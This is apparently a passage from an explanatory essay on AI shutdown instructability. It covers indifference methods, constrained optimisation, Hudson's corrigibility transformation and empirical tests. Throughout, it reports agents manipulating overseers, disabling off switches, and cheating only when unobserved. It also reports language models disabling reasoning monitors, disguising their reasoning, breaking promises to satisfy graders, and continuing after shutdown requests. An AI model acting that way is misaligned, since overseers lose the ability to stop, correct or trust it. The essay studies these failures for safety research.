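Both results assume that the agent's best plan leaves the human vigilant. This assumption fails in Carey and Everitt's example, where the agent earns a small bonus by manipulating the human. The human is equally likely to want the agent to carry on or to stop, but a manipulated human asks for shutdown only half of the times they want it. The agent's normal reward is 1 for carrying on, plus the bonus γ if it manipulates, and its shutdown reward penalises carrying on.

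A utility indifferent agent considers only the cases without a request, where manipulation raises its average from 1 to 1 + γ. A causally indifferent agent gets the same gain under do(H=1). Under do(H=0) it stops either way, so it loses nothing by manipulating. Both agents therefore manipulate to get the bonus, then obey whatever request they receive.

Carey and Everitt report that the human averages −1/4, whereas shutdown would have given 0. Their printed formulas don't produce that figure, but the example works with other numbers. Suppose the agent carrying on is worth 1 to a human who wants it to and −4 to one who doesn't. Without manipulation, the human averages 0.5. With manipulation, the human averages 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.5, because a quarter of the time the agent carries on when the human would rather it stopped.

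Whether the two agents are instructable depends on the sign of γ. If γ were negative, so that manipulation slightly lowered the normal reward, both would leave the human alone and be instructable. At γ = 0, they might or might not. Neither method makes γ negative, so a designer has to hope the task already rewards keeping people informed, or add a reward for it. Carey lists this as an open problem, because the field still lacks a theory of how to give an AI system an incentive to supply its overseer with the information they need. The two methods also provide no incentive for caution. If the wire machine could save a little by running the cellar's pumps from its own power supply, both methods would let it do so.

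### Imposing the conditions directly

Carey and Everitt propose constrained optimisation instead. The agent maximises the expected value of its ordinary reward, but may choose only among policies that are obedient and cautious and that ensure vigilance. If any policy meets these conditions, the algorithm returns a shutdown instructable one, because the conditions are the definition of shutdown instructability.

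The wire machine's ordinary reward is the score from the first example, plus 1 for selling the copper or switching off the operator's log.

| Policy | Ordinary score | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Scrap the wire, keep the log | 10.9 | Obedience |
| Sever the wire, keep the log | 8.9 | Obedience |
| Leave the old wire, keep the log | 5.5 | Obedience |
| Repair the wire, hide the log | 5 | Vigilance |
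| Repair the wire, keep the log | 4 | None |

The machine repairs the wire and keeps the log, although this has the lowest score in the table. This requires no compensating reward, imagined request or tuning of k.

But the machine would still gain from being harder to stop. Severing the wire still scores 4.9 higher than repairing it, and only the constraint rules out severing. If the machine's model wrongly implied that the backup transmits every press, severing the wire would count as obedient and the machine would do it. In general, such an optimiser picks the highest-scoring policy that counts as obedient under its model, so it tends to find errors in the model. Soares and colleagues raised a similar objection to penalty terms. Utility indifference is less vulnerable to this error because it removes the gain from avoiding a stop.

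The algorithm also requires, for every policy the agent could adopt, the probability that the human is vigilant and the probability that the agent stops under do(H=0). Records of normal operation may not be enough to estimate the second probability, because they leave out requests that nobody would normally make. Carey and Everitt conclude that agents will probably need causal models to be robustly instructable.

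The algorithm also requires a policy to be obedient with certainty. Suppose a repaired wire transmits only 999 of every 1,000 presses. Then no policy in the table is obedient, so the algorithm has no policy to return. If the machine could also stay off all day, that would be its only permitted policy, and it would give up a score of about 4 a day because of a fault that matters on one day in 2,000.

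### Why certainty?

The reason for such strict conditions comes from non-obstruction, an idea Alex Turner proposed in 2020. People want to be able to correct an AI system partly because their values might change or might differ from what its designers assumed. A system passes Turner's test if it would leave people no worse off than if it were shut down, even if they had wanted something else. Michael Dennis suggested in a comment that corrigibility might be the only way to pass this test.

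Carey and Everitt turn this into a definition. Take a list of alternative utility functions for the human, each paired with a change in when they ask for shutdown. A policy is non-obstructive with respect to that list if, for every pair on it,

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}].$$

They then prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if a human who was vigilant before it is still vigilant after it.

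The proof that these two conditions are enough first shows that obedience still holds after any change in the human's values. The intervention do(H=0) overrides whatever rule the human follows for deciding what to ask for. The human's utility comes after shutdown in the diagram, so changing it doesn't affect whether the agent stops. Vigilance still holds by assumption. The earlier proof that instructable agents are beneficial then shows that the human does at least as well as with a stopped agent.

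For the other direction, Carey and Everitt take an agent that fails one of the conditions and construct values that expose the failure. If the agent sometimes ignores a shutdown request in some situation, they suppose the human makes the request there and loses α whenever the agent carries on. However rare the failure is, a large enough α makes the human's average utility lower than shutdown would give. If the human sometimes fails to ask when they should, Carey and Everitt apply the same penalty to those cases.

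The machine with the 0.999 wire is therefore obstructive for an operator who loses more than about 10,000 from each failed stop. The weakly instructable machine that obeys presses only on bad days is obstructive for much more ordinary values. If the operator has a sick child asleep upstairs and would now lose 20 from a noisy day's running, even on a good day, they press and the machine runs anyway. The chatbot that manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they ask fails in the same way. Carey and Everitt calculate that it would give users −1 if they came to care only about being obeyed, compared with 0 from shutdown.

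The theorem doesn't require caution because non-obstruction compares the agent only with its own shutdown. An agent that would flood the cellar if shut down can easily satisfy non-obstruction, since almost any outcome is better than a flood. The theorem also covers only changes in the operator's preferences that preserve vigilance. An operator who is always happy with how the agent runs counts as vigilant even if they never read the log, because they never need to shut the agent down. If their preferences change and they still don't read the log, they are no longer vigilant and the theorem doesn't apply.

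Designers who are willing to put a limit on the human's possible losses can tolerate some failures. Let δ be the probability that the agent is still running in a situation where stopping would have been better, and let B be the most by which running can turn out worse than stopping. The steps of the benefit proof then give

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] - \delta B.$$

For the 0.999 wire and a bad day worth −30, δ is 0.0005 and the possible shortfall is only 0.015 a day, which seems acceptable in exchange for a working machine. But a constrained optimiser would fail as often as the constraint permitted if failures raised its score. Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short of certainty, and leave to future work the question of when a method comes close enough to be safe in practice.

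### Who supplies the human's values?

Carey and Everitt themselves raise an objection to conditions that depend on U, the human's true utility. Designers who knew U could build an agent that maximised it, and would have much less need for a stop button. Corrigibility was meant to protect people when the designers have got the goal wrong, so an algorithm that requires the right goal as an input is not a satisfactory solution.

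The wire machine shows how this could go wrong. Suppose its designers believe that a bad day is worth 5 to the operator, when it is really worth −30. By their figures, running is always better than stopping, so the operator never needs to press and counts as vigilant whatever they can see. Hiding the log then breaks no constraint, so the mistake about U has disabled the condition that was meant to catch such mistakes. The machine repairs the wire and hides the log. Without the log, the operator presses at random and loses 5 a day.

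One reply is that a human can be vigilant without knowing all of U. A human who asks for shutdown too often is still vigilant, so the designers only have to identify some situations in which running is safe and have the operator press the button in all the others. Suppose four out of every five good days produce a familiar pattern in the log, and no bad day does. An operator who presses whenever the pattern is missing gains 4 a day on average, compared with 5 for one who can recognise every good day. The loss is modest, and the designers avoid having to value every other situation. However, this depends on the log being accurate, and a machine that scores by running would gain from faking the pattern.

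Carey and Everitt list methods that might bring designers close to vigilance without a full account of U. AI advisers could debate a plan in front of the human, an agent could learn to explain the consequences of what it proposes, and interpretability tools might detect lies. For caution, they suggest penalties that favour small or reversible effects. They also note that instructability could help even designers who knew U, because it protects the human if U changes.

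In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent tries to maximise the human's utility U while inferring it from what the human does. Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent is shutdown aligned, meaning it stops whenever stopping is better, but only under demanding conditions. The agent must be able to work out the human's values exactly, control its own shutdown, and know what the human has seen. The human must never ask for shutdown needlessly.

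They also describe a case in which this agent does harm. An operator wants one of three things, one of which is for the agent to stop. Manipulating the operator brings some benefit but distorts what they ask for. An agent that thinks it knows the distortion will manipulate the operator and then correct for the distortion when interpreting the request. If the distortion differs from what the agent expected, the agent misreads the operator. An agent that leaves the operator alone and does as they ask gains a little less than a successful manipulator, but it does equally well whichever kind of operator it has.

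Hudson instead secures obedience by changing the agent's goal, and leaves vigilance and caution to depend on the designers' original goal, as they did in the results on indifference. If the original goal slightly favours hiding the log, Hudson's guarantee of obedience gives the agent no reason to keep the log.

### What counts as off?

Obedience doesn't mention the human's values, but it requires a definition of shutdown. All three algorithms require one too, since the two indifference methods penalise an agent for S ≠ 0 and constrained optimisation requires S = 0 after a request. Soares and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that this definition is important, and Carey and Everitt say it has had little attention since.

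A narrow definition of shutdown is easy to satisfy without giving people control. If S = 0 means only that the wire machine's power is off, the machine can set up a helper program on a rented server that keeps working after every press, and still count as perfectly obedient. A broad definition can be impossible to satisfy. If S = 0 means that the machine no longer affects the world at all, goods it sold before the press violate the condition, so no policy is obedient and constrained optimisation returns nothing.

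If a system that runs an electricity network has an orderly shutdown, handing over its work before it turns off, caution is much easier to satisfy. But the system then has to keep acting for a while after the human has told it to stop, and a single yes-or-no request gives the human no further say over what it does in that time.

Defining a subagent is just as hard. Hudson assumes a known list of the actions that create agents outside people's control, and says that a full definition is beyond the paper's scope. As a short-term approximation, Hudson suggests listing actions that train a neural network on a goal that would make it resist correction. That list would not include building the wire machine's helper if the helper were an ordinary program with no neural network.

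## Can a learning system be trained with the path cut?

The wire machine works out its best action from an objective and a model of the world that its designers wrote down, but most AI systems get their behaviour from training. A designer who removes a path from the objective still has to check whether the trained system behaves as though the path were missing. There are few experiments on this, and most use toy environments.

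### An ice cream and a list of articles

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in two simulations. These objectives count an action's effects along only some causal paths. In the first simulation, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short route would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way. The agent can push them into a river, and the person's position is the variable the designers want to protect.

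An ordinary agent barges, takes the short way and earns 10. An agent with the path-specific objective scores each plan as though the person will stay where they are now, so it gains nothing by barging, goes the long way and earns 1. On a corrected score that subtracts 11 for barging, the ordinary agent gets −1 and the path-specific agent still gets 1.

One version of the agent with the path-specific objective acted at random one time in ten, so it sometimes barged by accident. It then took the short way, since the person was already in the river. Farquhar and colleagues think designers would often want this, because the agent adapts to changes it had no reason to cause. This behavior is less welcome with a stop button. An agent with this kind of objective wouldn't cut the button's wire, but it would take advantage of a wire that had already broken, and its objective wouldn't reward mending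 it.

The second simulation is the article recommender whose users become more interested in whatever topics they see. It serves ten types of user and earns a reward for each click. Users who click become more likely to return. Farquhar and colleagues protected the users' tastes but not their loyalty, since a recommender may fairly build loyalty through good service. The recommenders were small neural networks that learned from clicks. Every ten steps, copies of the best ones replaced the worst, which favored any recommender whose users had become more predictable.

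To cut the path through tastes, the experimenters changed the score that decided which recommenders to copy. They tried three versions, which counted clicks as if tastes had stayed as they were at the start, as if users had been seeing random recommendations, or as if each user had drifted slightly towards a favourite topic. Over 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in tastes without stopping it, and the random-recommendation version slowed it slightly more than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and training took less than 15% longer. A rival method, which moved recommenders to new groups of users at every step, did better early on but ended with more drift, because it made recommendations more accurate and so users saw the same topics more often.

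These results depended on causal knowledge that designers rarely have. The experimenters had the simulation's equations, so they knew each user type's tastes, how likely a user with different tastes would be to click, and how tastes respond to recommendations. A real company can record who clicked, but not who would have clicked if its earlier recommendations hadn't changed users' tastes. For a stop button, designers would need to know whether and when the operator would have pressed it under some trusted policy, and what would have happened that day given those presses.

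### Learning rules that ignore an override

Some learning algorithms leave out a causal path without anyone having to model it. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning ignores interruptions in the long run, while ordinary Sarsa learns to avoid them. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to any case where the executed action differs from the one the system chose, whether because a supervisor stepped in or because the machine was damaged.

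In one of Langlois and Everitt's tests, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. If the agent goes to reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the place it did not choose. Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms 100 times each, and each reached the same policy every time. The average rewards below follow from the payoffs. The last two columns come from two grid worlds they adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds*.

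| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables its off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

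Virtual Sarsa is the repaired version of Sarsa, and Empirical Sarsa is the ordinary version. Evolution strategies try variations on a whole policy and keep those that earn the most reward, so they pick up any connection between policy and reward, including one that runs through the supervisor. Here they produced an agent that behaves well in simulation in order to cheat in reality. An agent that behaved well in both would have averaged 1.8. Q-learning did worst, but Langlois and Everitt argue that it may be preferable because the supervisor can see from its failures that the reward has a flaw.

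Ignoring overrides can hurt an agent's performance, as the whisky example shows. Drinking the whisky gives a small reward, but it makes many of the agent's later moves random, so the goal is harder to reach. An algorithm that ignores overrides plans as if drinking won't affect its later moves, so the agent drinks. None of the four algorithms got both grid worlds right. A designer could get both right with Q-learning by treating interruptions as overrides and drunkenness as part of the environment, but would have to decide in advance how to classify each one. This is similar to choosing where to cut the machine's wire.

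### Rewarding an agent as though it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* goes further, with a recipe for changing the reward itself. Its author, Rubi Hudson, starts from almost any goal G, as long as the goal does not value its own survival for its own sake. The recipe has three steps:

1. The agent stops planning ahead. As soon as it selects an action, it receives the total reward that G predicts from then on.
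2. The agent gets the option to refuse, at no cost, any update sent through an official channel. An update may be a new goal or a shutdown.
3. The agent's reward is always the prediction for the case in which it refuses, even when it accepts. It also gets a small bonus for accepting.

If $a_0$ means taking action a while refusing updates and $a_1$ means taking it while accepting them, the new reward in situation s is

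$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta\,\mathbf{1}_{i=1},$$

where $Q_G$ is the predicted long-run reward under G and δ is the bonus. When refusing is free, an agent that pursued G would have no reason to spend anything on blocking updates in other ways, so the predictions stop favouring such plans. The bonus then tips the agent towards accepting. It depends on the agent's willingness to accept, whether or not an update arrives, so the agent gains nothing by provoking one. Hudson proves that the new goal earns as much as the old one up to the first update request, provided that the rest of the world doesn't react to which goal the agent has.

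Suppose the wire machine's stop signal goes to its software, which can ignore the signal without penalty. A machine that refuses to stop runs all day whatever state its wire is in, so the predictions are 10 for leaving the wire alone, 9 for repairing it, 9 for severing it and 11 for selling the copper. With the bonus, the machine is willing to stop whenever a signal reaches it, but it sells the wire that carries the signal. It had the same values under utility indifference, which also gave it no incentive to keep the wire working. Hudson notes that disrupting the update channel must leave the agent at least slightly worse off, and that an agent may still prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect.

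The extension to new agents uses the same method. An agent that can refuse updates on behalf of everything it builds loses nothing by building agents that people can correct. Hudson then subtracts a penalty for building any other kind of agent and applies the transformation to the result. The penalty is larger than the gap between the best and worst actions under the original goal. The proof covers agents that build further agents, but it relies on a known list of the actions to penalise. None of the paper's experiments includes an agent that builds another.

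### What the grid worlds found

In Hudson's first test, an agent has to cross two tiles to reach a goal worth 32. Each tile sends a shutdown signal nine times in ten. One is an official channel and the other is not, and each has a button that disables it. The agent should disable only the unofficial tile and accept a shutdown from the official one. Hudson trained five kinds of agent 64 times each. These are the results when the unofficial tile was already off:

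| Training | Accepted shutdown | Disabled the official tile | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed reward | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| Ordinary reward | 8% | 0% | 89% |
| Bonus of 2 for shutting down | 8% | 0% | 88% |
| Bonus of 128 for shutting down | 9% | 0% | 89% |
| Ordinary reward, unable to refuse | 2% | 80% | 70% |

The transformed agent accepted nearly every signal it received. When the official tile was off and the unofficial one was on, it reached the goal in every run, so it hadn't simply learned to shut down. Forcing obedience usually makes the agent seek out the button, as the bottom row shows.

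The large-bonus row is a reason for some caution about the comparison. Shutting down earned that agent four times as much reward as the goal, yet it accepted shutdown in only 9% of runs. All five agents began with practice runs in which they refused every shutdown, and then had only 1,024 episodes to learn something else. The large-bonus agent evidently didn't learn what its reward favoured. The transformed reward arrives as soon as the agent chooses, which may make it easier to learn from, so part of its advantage may be faster learning.

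The second test has less of this problem, because training began by reinforcing acceptance and refusal equally. An agent collects ripe and unripe fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggers an update that makes it collect only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed agent accepted an update in 98% of runs and the ordinary one in 5%. An agent that couldn't refuse picked 0.33 supervised fruits per run, versus 7.82 for the ordinary agent, so it had learned to avoid its supervisors. A large bonus worked almost as well as the transformation where fruit was plentiful, but where fruit was scarce, the acceptance rate was 74% with the bonus and 95% with the transformation.

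Training such an agent requires estimating what it would have earned by refusing, while it is learning not to refuse. Hudson suggests letting the "accept" option take effect only some of the time during training. For a similar reason, Orseau and Armstrong needed interruptions to fail sometimes.

Hudson also tested three language models, but changed their instructions instead of training them. The models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, while a monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it saw an intention to cheat. When their goal was to pass without getting caught and they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With instructions based on the transformation, that figure fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to about 0.1%. But in those instructions, Hudson told the models to act as though they would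 disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor". A model that simply follows instructions would produce the same result, so the experiment is weak evidence of what training on the transformed reward would do.

### One learner, two diagrams

Taken alone, the first step of Hudson's recipe turns a long-term goal into an immediate reward without changing which actions are best. An agent that blocked updates for the sake of its future would still block them, because the immediate reward is a prediction of that future. As Hudson puts it, the incentive becomes terminal instead of instrumental. In a diagram of this agent, no path leads from its action through the future to its reward, so the path test rules out an instrumental control incentive on the future even though the agent still blocks updates.

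The same difficulty appears in Carey's two diagrams of one Q-learner, an example he credits to Paul Christiano. The future state lies on a path to utility if the whole learner counts as the agent, but not if only the part that picks actions does. Treating the part that estimates rewards as a second decision-maker, whose goal is accurate prediction, doesn't change which variables pass the test.

Carey wants a principled way to settle which variables count as decisions. One approach looks for the separate causal mechanisms in a system, but its answer still depends on what the analyst counts as a mechanism. The diagrams of Langlois and Everitt raise the same issue, since they show what an algorithm optimises but not necessarily the environment it learns from. In the whisky world, the diagram for Q-learning contains no overrides, but the agent still staggers. So Hudson's best evidence is that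 the trained agents left the official button alone, because that result doesn't depend on where anyone draws the agent's boundary.

### When a system learns to please its grader

Even a faultless objective only determines which behaviour training rewards. A system can earn that reward because it has adopted the intended goal, or because it has learned to work out what its grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a method meant to distinguish the two, which changes what a model believes about the grader and checks whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

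The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these goals. This conflict matters because a model that learned only what the grader rewarded might assume everyone wanted the same thing and do it to be helpful.

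The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. In a second test, on falsifying reports, the gap was also small early in training and large later.

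Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. It identified the right authority in nearly every comparison, though the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. Across the o3 versions, preferences about coding style also shifted towards the grader as training went on, clearly on two of the four main coding tests and with mixed results on the other two. The results are good evidence that this kind of training can make a model try to please the grader, but they don't show how common this is in released models.

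Suppose designers trained a system like the wire machine for causal indifference, using a grader that penalised every failed stop. A system whose only goal was a favourable verdict from the grader would keep its wire in repair as long as it expected the grader to check. During training, it would be hard to distinguish from a system with the intended goal, because both would earn the same reward. It would also have a stake in whatever determines the verdict, and a diagram of the wire and the button has no node for that.

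Hudson gives a partial answer. The agent receives the transformed reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so tampering comes too late to affect that reward. Hudson proves that this protection still holds if the agent mistakenly learns to value the reward signal itself, as long as it cares only about the immediate reward. Hudson thinks it reasonable to expect such short-sightedness by default, but says nobody can be certain how training changes a neural network.

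### Language models and shutdown

*ShutdownMod* gives some idea of how current language models behave without any such method. It inserted a shutdown request partway through recorded software tasks and let the model verify the request's signature. In 63,000 tests of seven models, the models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests on one benchmark, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate for any model on one set of tasks was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B. Some models carried on even after verifying the request, and explained that they had work to finish.

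Without the signature check, noncompliance was usually much higher. On the benchmark of command-line tasks, it rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23% for Claude Fable 5. But a model that stops readily may also stop for the wrong people. When the experimenters hid shutdown requests in files the models read while working, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen obeyed none.

These tests measure only what a model does after a request, which Carey and Everitt call D2. They leave out D1, what the model does before the request, because the recording fixes that part and the model has no chance to cut a wire or hide a log. Such interference does occur, since OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them, though it had no satisfying explanation of the cause.

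As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have trained a language model on utility indifference, causal indifference or a path-specific objective for shutdown. The nearest work follows Elliott Thornley's proposal for agents that have no preference between futures of different lengths. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) trains agents with a reward that shrinks when they keep choosing futures of the same length. This encourages an agent to choose at random how long it runs, while doing its task well for whichever length it gets. Thorstad explains that the measure of neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each available length.

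In grid worlds, the agents scored close to the maximum on both neutrality and usefulness. They were 11% or 18% more useful than agents with a conventional reward, depending on the learning algorithm. Cullen and colleagues then fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them in a new kind of situation, where they could pay to influence when shutdown came. Qwen's average probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before fine-tuning, and on 1% or fewer afterwards.

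The second measure makes the change look more complete than it was. A model that samples its answers from its own probabilities would still give something up to influence its shutdown between a fifth and a third of the time. The result is still encouraging, because Cullen and colleagues had not trained the models on such choices. But a model that was perfectly neutral about when it stops would have no reason to give up anything to influence its shutdown, just as an indifferent wire machine has no reason to give up anything for a new wire.
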